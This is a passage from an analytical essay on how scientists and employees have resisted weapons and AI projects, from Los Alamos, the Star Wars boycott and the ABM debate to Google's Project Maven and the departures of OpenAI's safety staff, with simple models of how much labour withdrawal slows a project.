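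Scientists who stayed for the most common reasons therefore put off objecting until the bomb existed. By then they could still argue about its use, but they could no longer prevent that use by refusing to build the bomb.

Some of them may also have known less than Rotblat. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he said that Chadwick saw intelligence that other staff did not. His interviewer, the historian Martin Sherwin, had not known that anyone at Los Alamos had heard the news by October, and recalled that the physicist Philip Morrison was still looking for signs of a German project until quite late. Ignorance could explain why people stayed that winter, but not why they stayed after Germany surrendered in May.

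Rotblat was allowed to leave but not to explain why, so his example could not influence his colleagues. In Hirschman's terms, he had exit without voice. Security officers had compiled a dossier alleging that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that its dates were impossible, and the chief of intelligence conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. His colleagues gave him a farewell party without learning the real reason.

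### The boycott of Star Wars research

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to find a way of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The result was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down missiles that critics called Star Wars. In 1985 physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures for a pledge neither to seek nor to accept SDI money. The text, which the American Physical Society has reproduced, warned that the involvement of prestigious institutions would help the programme win support in Congress, so the signers were withholding their reputations as well as their labour.

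By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The signers included 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. If an organisation lost 57 per cent of its researchers and replaced none, its output would fall by about a third under the formula with β at 0.5.

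SDI lost far less than that, because universities did little of its work. *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1986), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives the SDI office's breakdown of $959 million of its 1985 contracts by type of contractor. Businesses held 83 per cent of that money and universities 1.9 per cent, or $18.6 million. If money is a rough guide to labour, a complete and permanent refusal by every university would have reduced the programme's output by about 1 per cent.

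There were also plenty of researchers to replace those who refused. The SDI office said that it had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals from researchers in early 1986 and could afford to fund a tenth of them. Officials had an interest in making the boycott look futile, but Lisbeth Gronlund, who helped to start it at Cornell, conceded that many people were still willing to do the work.

Willingness to work on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) varied by field. In the autumn of 1985, Physics Today reported that 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed a pledge to refuse SDI money. Meanwhile, between a fifth and a quarter of Cornell's electrical engineers had shown some interest in SDI contracts. Some later took the money. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* describes a Cornell engineer who saw SDI as a way to pay for research on semiconductor crystals.

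Staff at government and industrial laboratories had little control over where their funding came from, so for some of them signing would have meant promising to resign. A group of them wrote to Congress instead. The boycott was therefore strongest among people who risked little by refusing and whom the programme needed least.

Budget figures from the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency (MDA), in billions of dollars, show what happened to the money.

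| Fiscal year | President's request | Appropriated by Congress | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 78% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 76% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 67% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 69% |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 82% |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 87% |
| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 64% |

SDI funding doubled in the year the signatures came in and kept rising until 1990. Hale told Congress in *Statement of Robert F. Hale* (1987) that SDI's share of the Pentagon's research and development money had grown from 4 per cent in 1984 to 9 per cent in 1987.

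At most, the pledge helped to restrain the programme's growth by influencing Congress; it did not leave the programme short of researchers. Congress never gave Reagan all he asked for. When a Senate committee cut the 1987 request, its members cited tight budgets and growing doubts about whether the system would work, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Scientists had certainly encouraged those doubts. But Congress had also cut the 1985 request, before the pledge existed, and although the cut grew to a third of the request in 1987, the administration was by then asking for far more. Because funding did not fall until 1991, it is also impossible to tell from this case how the Soviet Union would have responded if the boycott had shrunk SDI.

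### A resignation with reasons attached

David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for Navy aircraft, had no objection to weapons in general. In 1985 the SDI office appointed him, at $1,000 a day, to a panel of nine experts on the computing that missile defence would need. He attended one meeting, thought about the problem and resigned on 28 June.

Parnas sent eight short essays with his letter and later published them as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas 1985). He argued that programmers make large systems reliable by running them in real conditions and fixing what goes wrong, which nobody could do with missile defence. The software would have to tell warheads from decoys whose characteristics nobody knew in advance, over a network that the enemy might be disrupting, and an attack would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. He concluded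 that nobody could be confident beforehand that the system would work, even if it turned out to.

*Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) reports the response of Commander James Offutt of the Pentagon's SDI office. He said that Parnas was probably right about current programming methods, but that the research was meant to find new ones. Offutt thought computer simulation could provide realistic tests, an option Parnas had considered and rejected. Parnas also predicted that the office would easily find experts who disagreed with him, since many saw SDI as a rich source of research money.

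His resignation did not reduce spending on the software. According to GAO, the budget for systems concepts and battle management rose from $100 million in 1985 to $227 million in 1986. Between early 1986 and early 1987, the administration raised its planned 1988 spending in this category from $564 million to $627 million, while trimming its plan for SDI as a whole. Criticism of the software may even have helped increase its budget, because officials could present each unsolved problem as a reason for more research.

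Parnas still achieved more than Rotblat could in 1944, because he could publish his reasons. Newspapers reported them, and other specialists could check the argument without trusting him. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985) reports that he repeated it to a congressional committee in December. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), he said he had expected to lose all his military contracts and was surprised to keep them. Colleagues who privately doubted Reagan's version of SDI told him that the program was good for their laboratories. Money seems to have mattered more to them than fear of punishment.

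### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven began as a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google was working on it under an 18-month contract when about 4,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in the spring of 2018. They asked him to cancel the contract and to promise that Google would never build "warfare technology" (Software Ethics Casebook). About a dozen people resigned. One of them told Gizmodo (2018) that the company's response to staff concerns had become less and less impressive.

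On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) attributes the decision to the protest, and the timing supports that. A dozen resignations could not have left Google short of engineers, so its managers had more reason to worry about the thousands who had signed and might leave later, and about the engineers they hoped to hire.

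However, the Pentagon lost very little work. Google kept working on Maven until the contract ended in March 2019, and The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had not promised to avoid other military AI contracts. Google's staff had changed what their own employer did, but Palantir, a data-analysis company, became Maven's main software supplier, and the American military was still using the system in 2026.

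The change at Google did not last either. In June 2018 the company published AI principles that ruled out weapons, but it dropped that commitment in February 2025, and by May 2026 it had a new AI contract with the Pentagon. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that the staff who objected now had limited leverage. When several companies can do the same work, managers who give in to their staff lose the contract without stopping the project. Managers can use that as an argument for refusing their staff's demands.

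### When leavers join or found a competitor

The formula counts only the employer's loss, but in a commercial race the people who leave usually go on working in the same field. Suppose two companies are the same size, β is 0.5, and 5 per cent of the first company's researchers move to the second. If the first company replaces 80 per cent of them from outside the industry, its output falls by 0.5 per cent. The second company's staff grows by 5 per cent, and its output rises by about 2.5 per cent, so the departures speed up the race. This effect disappears if the second company would have hired equally good people anyway.

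According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, several people concerned about safety left OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in 2021. Among them were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. By leaving because they distrusted how OpenAI was building AI, they added another frontier developer to the race.

Whether founding Anthropic made the race faster or more dangerous depends on what the founders would otherwise have done. If they had stayed at OpenAI, their work would have strengthened it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic was meant to reduce the risk from the whole industry by developing safety methods and practices that others could adopt. He concedes that this works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Another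 leading company also makes restraint harder to coordinate, because any agreement needs one more member. The safety benefits would have to outweigh both harms, which is hard to judge because no one can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

### The staff revolt of 2023

The most powerful threat to withhold labour in AI so far reversed a decision by OpenAI's board, which was supposed to oversee the company. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. About 95 per cent of the staff then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back within days.

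If 95 per cent of the staff had left and nobody had replaced them, output would have fallen by 78 per cent according to the formula with β at 0.5. In practice, OpenAI would have nearly ceased to exist. The threat to leave was also credible, because Microsoft had offered the staff jobs. They could have resumed much the same work there, so leaving would have hurt the board far more than it hurt them.

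The revolt was about more than the pace of development. Reports at the time said the directors believed that Altman had misled them, and many employees may have cared most about their colleagues, their shares or the company's survival. But the revolt showed that staff can threaten to leave together to oppose people trying to restrain a company, as well as to support them. Several of the employees most worried about safety apparently did not sign the letter, including Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the control of future AI systems, though he too called on the board to resign.

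A threat by most of the staff is also easier to make when it suits their interests. Many of OpenAI's employees owned a stake in the company they were defending. Staff who want their employer to slow down are asking colleagues to risk income and status, so fewer are likely to sign.

### The safety staff who left in 2024

By May 2024, Transformer had counted eight recent departures from OpenAI among people known for their concern about safety. The company had dismissed two of them for allegedly leaking information. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, had led the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power. Leike said the team had struggled to get enough, and safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed the team and spread its work across the company.

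By August, about 16 of the roughly 30 people at OpenAI working on the safety of future, highly capable systems remained, according to Daniel Kokotajlo in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. Kokotajlo had himself left because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. He said the others had not coordinated their departures but were "individually giving up".

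Applied to that group alone, with β at 0.5 and no replacements, the formula gives a fall in safety output of about 27 per cent. The departures removed few of the people who were making the models more capable. If dissenters work mostly on safety, their exit can leave a company moving at nearly the same speed with less care, which is an escalation in risk.

Some of that safety work moved elsewhere. Leike and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic to work on safety, and Sutskever started his own company. OpenAI therefore lost more than the field did. But a safety researcher at one company cannot easily test or delay another company's unreleased model.

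Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded publicly to the departures by saying they would accept later releases if the company needed more time to meet its safety standard. They did not give a date or name a product they would delay. Axios thought the exits were at least as likely to be the last of the opposition to OpenAI's strategy of speed as a sign of a wider split.

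### What job applicants can change

People can also refuse to join a company. Amodei argues that this puts pressure on competitors. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because of a responsible practice. When such candidates accept, he asks them to describe that practice to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in it.

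Candidates who turn down job offers and explain why could plausibly put pressure on a company. A company learns little from an unexplained rejection, but it has an incentive to change when several good candidates give the same reason. It does not yet rely on these candidates as it does on employees who might resign, so the pressure comes mainly from the candidates it still hopes to hire.

Amodei has a stake in this argument, though, because it is also a reason to join his company. He doesn't name a competitor that changed or a practice it adopted. Companies might also copy a practice because customers, journalists or governments want it, and he says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Better evidence would be a competitor's internal records showing that it lost job candidates because it lacked a practice, then adopted it soon afterwards.

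Even if Amodei is right, some practices will spread more easily than others. A company can publish a safety report or fund a research team without falling behind. If candidates prefer an employer that delays its models, a competitor that also delays may gain recruits but lose customers. Recruitment pressure is therefore more likely to make companies add precautions than slow down.

### Leaving or staying

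A single employee who is easy to replace has almost no effect on the pace of the work by leaving. An employee who stays can still object, notice problems and influence the next decision, but this is a good reason to stay only if someone listens. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time before he reached a breaking point. An employee whose objections never change anything is contributing labour, and perhaps a reputation, to a project they oppose.

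Threatening to leave can have more influence than leaving, as it did for the Sea Lords in 1909. In the formula, if a scattered 5 per cent resign and are mostly replaced, their employer loses two days in a year. A joint, believable threat by 30 per cent who are hard to replace puts ten weeks at risk before any of them leaves. If they do leave, the colleagues who remain are, on average, more comfortable with the project, which makes the next protest harder to organise.

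Staying also carries a risk, as Los Alamos showed. People who mean to object later can always find a reason to wait for the next result, and each result makes their labour less necessary. An employee who stays to have influence could decide in advance what would make them leave, such as the company skipping a test or breaking a promise, and ask colleagues to agree to the same condition.

Leaving makes most sense when the employee has stopped being heard and can speak more freely outside. Parnas gave up a minor advisory post and gained a national audience for an argument that the Pentagon could not easily dismiss. Kokotajlo said he had given up shares in OpenAI so that he could criticise it. The effect on the race also depends on where dissenters go next. Joining a competitor's model-building team may speed up the race, whereas going to work for a regulator, a university or an outside testing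 group takes labour out of it.

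## Taking the objection to lawmakers and the public

David Parnas drew publicity, but the programme's budget was not cut as a result. To stop a programme, dissenters have to persuade someone with power over it. For American weapons, that can be Congress, which votes on funding every year. Insiders who have lost the argument within the government can give legislators the expertise to question what the military tells them.

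To succeed with lawmakers and the public, dissenters need a technical objection that other experts can check and a legislator willing to sponsor it. Few legislators vote on technical grounds alone, so it helps if a local or budgetary interest wants the same outcome. Dissenters also need a decision point, such as a vote on funds, before the programme has gone too far. The American debate of 1967 to 1972 over anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors for destroying incoming nuclear missiles, had all of these.

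### The advisers lose inside the government

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, President Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) to give him technical advice that did not come from the armed services. On its advice he declined to deploy an anti-ballistic missile system, and President Kennedy's science advisers persuaded him to do the same. In 1967 Defence Secretary Robert McNamara, who also opposed deployment, brought every past and present presidential science adviser and director of defence research to President Johnson. All but John Foster, the serving research director, advised against deployment (Primack and von Hippel, *Advice and Dissent*, 1974).

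Johnson was not persuaded. Republicans were preparing to accuse him of an "ABM gap" in the 1968 election, much as Kennedy had used the missile gap in 1960. In September 1967 McNamara announced Sentinel, a light system against the few missiles China might someday have. He told his audience that seven eminent scientists had unanimously opposed a heavy system against Soviet missiles, but did not mention that six of them had also opposed a light one.

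Other official experts thought a defence could work. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1966), which advised the Pentagon, had concluded that rapid deployment was feasible and that upgrades could keep the system effective against China, and possibly against the Soviet Union.

### The problem of decoys

Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, physicists who had advised the government on ABMs, took the case to the public in *Scientific American* in March 1968. Garwin's *My Seven Decades of Science “Advising”* describes the article as a public summary of work on PSAC panels. The article grew out of talks the two had given the previous December, for which Bethe had obtained the Defence Department's permission to use formerly secret material.

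They argued that an attacker could get past the defence with fairly cheap countermeasures. Sentinel relied mainly on Spartan, a missile with a range of about 400 miles that would explode a nuclear warhead near its target above the atmosphere. There, with no air to slow it, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and radar may not be able to tell them apart. Clouds of metal strips can also hide a warhead, and a nuclear explosion at high altitude can blind the radar.

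If each attacking missile carries one warhead and d decoys, a defender who cannot distinguish them needs 1 + d interceptors per missile. The full system that President Nixon later proposed would have had about 900 interceptors. Thirty missiles with 29 balloons each would present it with

30 × (1 + 29) = 900

objects, enough to use up every interceptor even if all of them worked and could reach their targets. A shorter-range missile, Sprint, could wait until the atmosphere had slowed the balloons and exposed the warheads, but each Sprint site could protect only a small area. Supporters of Sentinel assumed that China's first missiles would not carry good decoys. Bethe replied, in Time's *The ABM*, that China would probably design its missiles with the American defence in mind.

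The scientists also thought that an ABM system would provoke the Soviet Union into building more missiles. The United States had already reacted this way to Soviet defenses. The Pentagon had used the fewer than 100 interceptors around Moscow to justify developing thousands of extra warheads.

Neither side had much data. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser and an opponent of the system, told Time that people picked numbers that seemed rational and used them to make whatever point suited them. In June 1968, three months after the article appeared, Senator John Sherman Cooper tried to delay spending on the system for a year. He lost 34 to 52, according to Voteview's *90th Congress > Senate > Vote 469*.

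### Bombs in the backyard

The Pentagon then gave the scientists allies by choosing missile sites near cities. Eight of the first ten areas the Army announced were near major cities. The Spartan missile's range made such sites unnecessary, and McNamara had rejected a heavy defence of cities, but Foster and other officials wanted to keep that option open.

In late October 1968 John Erskine, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, read in his local paper that Sentinel missiles would be placed in the suburbs. Argonne did non-military research for the Atomic Energy Commission, and Erskine and some colleagues had discussed arms control over lunch for years. Primack and von Hippel's chapter *Stopping Sentinel* describes how the group prepared for two weeks, including telephoning the Sentinel command with questions, before going to the press as private citizens. On 15 November two-inch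 headlines about the missile sites appeared in Chicago.

The Army handled the protests badly. It declined to send anyone to a public meeting in the suburb of Westchester, where all but about 25 of nearly 400 people voted against the site. At a briefing, a colonel refused, for security reasons, to say how far from Chicago the missiles could be without losing effectiveness. The Argonne scientists told reporters that anyone could work out the distance from Spartan's published range.

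Local opposition did not always depend on scientists. In Seattle the mayor and residents wanted the site for a park, and physicists at the university helped them with the technical arguments. Around Boston residents led the campaign because the politically active scientists were busy in Washington. But in Chicago there is good evidence that the physicists changed people's minds. Clarence Pontius, a township official near the second proposed site, had complained that the physicists made flat statements without backing them up. Within days of a Pentagon briefing in December, local papers were quoting him making the physicists' arguments. A Defence Department study of newspaper editorials found that papers which had supported Sentinel began to oppose it when the nuclear physicists' protest started in Chicago.

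More than 2,000 people came to a meeting in Reading, Massachusetts, early in 1969. Patrick Friel, a former Army research official, wrote to Foster the next morning that if the rest of the country reacted the same way, Congress would probably have to cancel Sentinel. The new defence secretary, Melvin Laird, halted it in February. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later wrote that the aim was to "pull the teeth of public criticism" (Spinardi 2010, *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*).

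Most of the scientists feared the arms race far more than an accidental explosion in the suburbs, but the campaign's success depended on residents' alarm about the danger of an accident. The government could remove that danger by moving the missiles, and in March Nixon did so. He renamed the system Safeguard and gave it the main task of protecting Minuteman missile silos in thinly populated states.

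### The testimony and the tied vote

Once the sites were gone from the suburbs, the argument turned to whether the system would work. In 1968 the Senate Armed Services Committee heard no witnesses against the ABM. In March 1969 a subcommittee under Senator Albert Gore invited critics, and several former presidential science advisers testified.

The administration tried to show that independent scientists supported it. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, told the senators that he had consulted Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had led PSAC's panel on strategic weapons. Panofsky testified two days later that they had met by chance at an airport and talked for about half an hour. He then explained why he thought Safeguard unwise. Laird supplied a list of other scientists, three of whom agreed to testify. All three supported deployment, but none tried to rebut the technical objections.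 One argued that more research could soon produce a much better way to defend the missiles.

Nixon's own officials had similar doubts. Spinardi found that Kissinger told Nixon in March 1969 that they could not claim Safeguard would protect Minuteman from anything but very limited attacks. The Army later estimated that the first two sites would save only 20 Minuteman missiles, or 2 per cent of the force, from an all-out Soviet attack. In April 1970 Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, warned that the system would meet its specifications but contribute very little militarily. The critics were therefore right about much of the technology, and Nixon went ahead knowing its limits.

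The main Senate votes went as follows.

| Date | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1968 | Delay ABM spending for a year | 34 | 52 |
| 6 August 1969 | Bar all Safeguard funds, including research | 11 | 89 |
| 6 August 1969 | Bar Safeguard funds but allow research on other ABMs | 50 | 50 |
| 6 August 1969 | Allow research but bar deployment | 49 | 51 |
| August 1970 | Remove $322 million for more Safeguard sites | 47 | 52 |

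Many more senators were willing to oppose deployment if they could still support research. In the Congressional Record, Senator Edmund Muskie said that an antiballistic missile (ABM) system might one day be necessary, and that research would allow the country to build one that worked. The amendment that received a tie vote came from Senator Margaret Chase Smith, who would not vote for any money for Safeguard, even for research. The other opponents adopted her wording to get her vote.

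The tied vote was enough to defeat the amendment against Safeguard, because an amendment needs a majority, as Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* pointed out. Vice President Spiro Agnew often gets credit for saving Safeguard by breaking the tie, but Nixon's lobbying probably mattered more. In March one of Nixon's aides had expected Safeguard to lose by 58 votes to 42.

The opponents did better in committee over the next two years. Nixon had at first asked for money for only two sites, so he had to return to Congress for the rest. In 1970 Foster told Gore's subcommittee that a panel of scientists, some of them opponents of Safeguard, had found that the equipment would do the job. Two panel members, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to say that the panel had not found this. The Pentagon then released the report, which concluded that a more cost-effective defence of Minuteman was possible.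 The Armed Services Committee approved two more sites to protect missiles but rejected four meant mainly to protect the population from China. In 1971 the committee also refused an option to build a site at Washington.

Annual funding gave the dissenters several chances to win. (The AI company staff who signed a letter in July 2026 had no such regular vote to aim at, because their employers do not need Congress's money and the bills to regulate frontier AI had not passed.)

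### What produced the ABM Treaty

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each side to two sites and 200 interceptors. In 1974 they cut the limit to one site each. The Soviets kept their system around Moscow, and the Americans kept Safeguard in North Dakota. In October 1975, within days of that site becoming fully operational, the House of Representatives voted to deactivate it. Safeguard had cost more than $30 billion in 2010 prices.

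The scientists were only one cause of this outcome. The Vietnam War strained the budget, made many people distrust the Pentagon and reduced the Army's own interest in missile defence. But the war was already unpopular and the technical case already public in June 1968, when the opponents had only 34 votes, so neither can by itself explain why they had 50 a year later. The revolt over the sites came between the two votes, but so did an election. Some Democrats may also have found it easier to oppose Nixon's system than Johnson's.

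Supporters of Safeguard argued that funding it gave the Soviets a reason to negotiate. In 1970 the White House won over wavering senators with a telegram from the chief American negotiator, who said that expanding the system was essential to the talks. After the treaty, Deputy Defence Secretary Kenneth Rush called Safeguard a "catalyst" for the agreements, according to the U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*. The order of events gives this view some support. In 1967 McNamara failed to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the two sides should limit defences. In 1970, with Safeguard under way, the Soviets promptly accepted an American offer to limit each side to one site around its capital.

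However, Nixon does not seem to have planned from the start to trade Safeguard away. Spinardi found no decisive evidence in the archives, but notes that Nixon pushed hard for the parts of the system that would protect the population, which Congress liked least. In May 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that a complete ban was probably not in America's interest. Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American delegation, thought that the fight in Congress made Nixon more willing to trade. Laird told Congress that he had accepted the treaty because, after three and a half years of trying, he had concluded that lawmakers would never fund the whole system.

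Both explanations can be right. The Soviets had more reason to bargain while the Americans were building something, and Nixon had more reason to bargain once Congress made clear that he could not have all of it. If the Smith amendment had passed, he would have entered the talks that November with only a research programme. That would have weakened his position, though perhaps not by much. In January 1970 the State Department thought another step on Safeguard would improve America's bargaining power only "somewhat".

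The treaty restrained missile defences on both sides, and few dissenters see that happen to the programmes they oppose. It did not stop the build-up of warheads that ABMs had helped to justify. The United States kept putting several warheads on each missile, and the Soviet Union first tested such missiles in 1973.

### The test ban of 1963

Advisers had helped to produce an earlier treaty, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, without opposing the president in public. The treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It followed years of failed attempts to ban all tests (National Security Archive, 2003). Wiesner worked on those attempts as Kennedy's science adviser.

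The hardest problem was telling an underground test from an earthquake. In a *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Wiesner told Kennedy that unmanned seismic stations could reduce the number of inspections on Soviet soil but not replace them, as some officials claimed they would. In a memorandum to Fisher, he also urged the negotiators to settle the other terms of the treaty so that the United States would not seem half-hearted.

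In a 1986 interview (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting), Wiesner said that the Soviets offered two to four inspections a year and the Americans wanted six to eight. He thought five would have been a good compromise and that the exact number did not matter. Most of his colleagues doubted that anyone would ever carry out an inspection. The main purpose of inspections was to stop opponents at home from claiming that the Soviets were cheating undetected. But senators had warned Kennedy that they might reject the treaty, and Khrushchev told a reporter that he had not dared to ask his colleagues for more concessions. Both governments settled for a ban that left out underground tests and so needed no inspections.

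Wiesner thought that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had made both leaders readier to agree, and protesters outside the White House had kept Kennedy aware of radioactive fallout. The partial test ban dealt with the fallout but, in Wiesner's view, did nothing to stop the arms race. Underground testing proved more effective for developing weapons than the old methods. It also contributed to the ABM dispute, because years of tests in Nevada led to the idea of destroying missiles with X-rays from a nuclear explosion, according to Time's *How to Zap an ICBM*.

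The public therefore got what it had most visibly demanded in both cases, an end to fallout in 1963 and the removal of missiles from the suburbs in 1969. After that concession in the ABM debate, the scientists kept pressing their wider case in the next votes. In 1963 the president listened to his advisers, but there was no comparable campaign for a total test ban. Kennedy found great enthusiasm for a total ban when he toured the country after the treaty, and Wiesner believed Kennedy would have fought harder for it if he had known of that enthusiasm earlier.

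### The end of the committee

Nixon disbanded PSAC because of its members' opposition. In the autumn of 1972 the members met to discuss how to improve their relations with him, and learned of his decision. "We've been fired," said Luis Alvarez, who had lobbied for the hydrogen bomb in 1949. In January 1973 Nixon announced that he was also abolishing the White House science office and moving much of its work to the National Science Foundation.

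Guyford Stever, who ran the foundation, agrees in *Tumult* (Stever, 2002) that public opposition to the ABM, and to a supersonic airliner that Garwin had also criticised before Congress, was an immediate reason. But he calls it simplistic to blame the ABM alone. The National Security Council's staff had grown since 1961 and taken over much of PSAC's defence work, and presidents had been losing confidence in their science advisers since the Vietnam War.

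The dispute over whether advisers may publicly oppose a president has never been settled. Presidents need candid advice, and they may stop asking for it, or ask only loyal people, if they expect to hear it again from a witness in Congress. Foster added that scientists have no special competence in politics and should confine themselves to whether the equipment works. On the other hand, advisers' authority depends on the public's trust in their expertise. When past and present science advisers discussed this dilemma years later, they could not agree on a solution, according to The Scientist's *Mr. President, What About...?*

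Secrecy would also have left Congress dependent on what the administration chose to reveal. Nixon's aide Patrick Buchanan urged him to release secret information selectively to discredit Senator Edward Kennedy, a leading opponent of the ABM. "We've got the megaphone now; and we've got all the data," he wrote. The administration asked PSAC's serving members, almost all of whom opposed Safeguard, to keep their views confidential, while it cited scientists it had consulted as if they agreed with it.

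One possible rule is that advisers should keep their advice private unless the government misrepresents it. That rule would have allowed Drell and Goldberger to correct Foster, and Panofsky to explain what had happened at the airport. It would not have protected PSAC, since whistleblower law does not stop a president from dissolving a body that exists to advise him. Nixon moved the science office's responsibility for defence questions to the National Security Council and the Defence Department, whose claims PSAC was meant to check.

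## How organisations contain dissent and what protects it

President Nixon silenced his science advisers by abolishing their committee. Leaders seldom need to go that far. Many critics keep their jobs but lose their influence, and some barely notice, because their colleagues listen politely and then go ahead with their original plans.

### Heard and ignored

James Thomson, an East Asia specialist under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, left the government in 1966. Two years later, his *Atlantic* essay *How Could Vietnam Happen?* described how the administration had domesticated its dissenters. His main example was George Ball, the under secretary of state, who opposed a larger war. Once Ball began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate and occasionally asked for his opinion. This let Ball feel that he had fought for what was right and his colleagues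 feel that they had given the dovish option a full hearing, while the war kept growing. Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

Albert Hirschman used Thomson's account in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* to explain why the role of official dissenter weakens the person who holds it. Once everyone knows what the dissenter will say, they can discount it in advance. The dissenter can also keep the role only by staying on the team, and so gives up the threat to resign that the Sea Lords used in 1909.

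Ball wrote in his memoirs that Johnson called him the devil's advocate so that outsiders who heard of his opposition would think it was an exercise, and he resented scholars who took the label literally. But the label may have made his dissent less effective even though his views were sincere, as the assigned role did for the sincere critic in Charlan Nemeth's experiments. Thomson himself acknowledged that matters might have got worse faster without Ball.

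A manager can also contain dissent by agreeing with it, which gives the employee no reasons for refusal to argue against. Sherry reports in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* that the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo suggested to Sam Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety" and put more resources into safeguards. Kokotajlo said that Altman claimed to agree, but that very little changed.

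### The effectiveness trap

Thomson also described the "effectiveness trap". Officials prize their "effectiveness", the reputation and connections that make others listen to them, and fear that each objection uses some of it up. So they keep quiet about one decision to have influence over the next. The same reasoning stops them from resigning. Thomson noticed this reasoning even in wealthy and famous men whose careers could no longer suffer.

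A small calculation shows where the reasoning goes wrong. Suppose an official faces five equally important decisions, one a year. A first objection has a 20 per cent chance of changing the outcome. After that, colleagues regard the official as a nuisance, and each later objection has only a 10 per cent chance. The official reckons that speaking now gains 0.2 of a decision but takes 0.1 off each of the next four, a loss of 0.4, and so stays silent. But the first objection will do this damage whenever it comes. Objecting every time changes

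0.2 + (4 × 0.1) = 0.6

decisions on average, while waiting a year before starting changes only 0.5. Waiting makes sense only if a later decision matters more or the official will have a better argument by then.

In an arms race, the next decision usually seems to matter more than the last, because each new weapon is more powerful. Hirschman saw a similar problem with resigning. The more harm an organisation can do, the more reason its worried members have to leave, but the more they also feel they must stay to prevent the worst.

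### Keeping people uninformed or out of the room

General Groves divided the Manhattan Project into compartments, so that most people knew only what their own task required. He did this to hinder spies, but it also left many workers knowing too little to object. Those who did object had to rely on the project's own channels. Leo Szilárd sent his petition of July 1945 to the president through the Army. Groves held on to it until 1 August, and there is no sign that Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima five days later. The Army then kept it secret, which stopped Szilárd from publishing it that summer.

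Leaders can also stop inviting critics to meetings. Johnson did this to Vice President Humphrey, and Thomson saw it happen to whole groups of specialists. He wrote that fewer experts took part as a question became more sensitive and rose to more senior officials. Officials who knew Asia well tended to be pessimistic about Vietnam, and "can-do" men replaced them. Exclusion is easy for a leader because nobody has a right to be invited, so the critic cannot appeal.

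### The case of Robert Oppenheimer

Oppenheimer had chaired the committee that advised against the hydrogen bomb. By 1953 he was only a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which rarely called on him. That November William Borden, a former senior congressional aide on atomic matters, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to keep Oppenheimer away from secret information. In December Lewis Strauss, who had fought for the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and now chaired the AEC, told Oppenheimer he could resign or contest the charges, and Oppenheimer asked for a hearing.

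Most of the charges against Oppenheimer concerned communist friends and relatives, or a false story he had told security officers in 1943 about a friend who had sounded him out on passing information to the Soviets. The government had known nearly all of this when the AEC cleared him in 1947. But one charge concerned advice the government had asked him for. It alleged that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, had continued to do so after Truman decided to develop it, and had helped persuade other scientists not to work on it.

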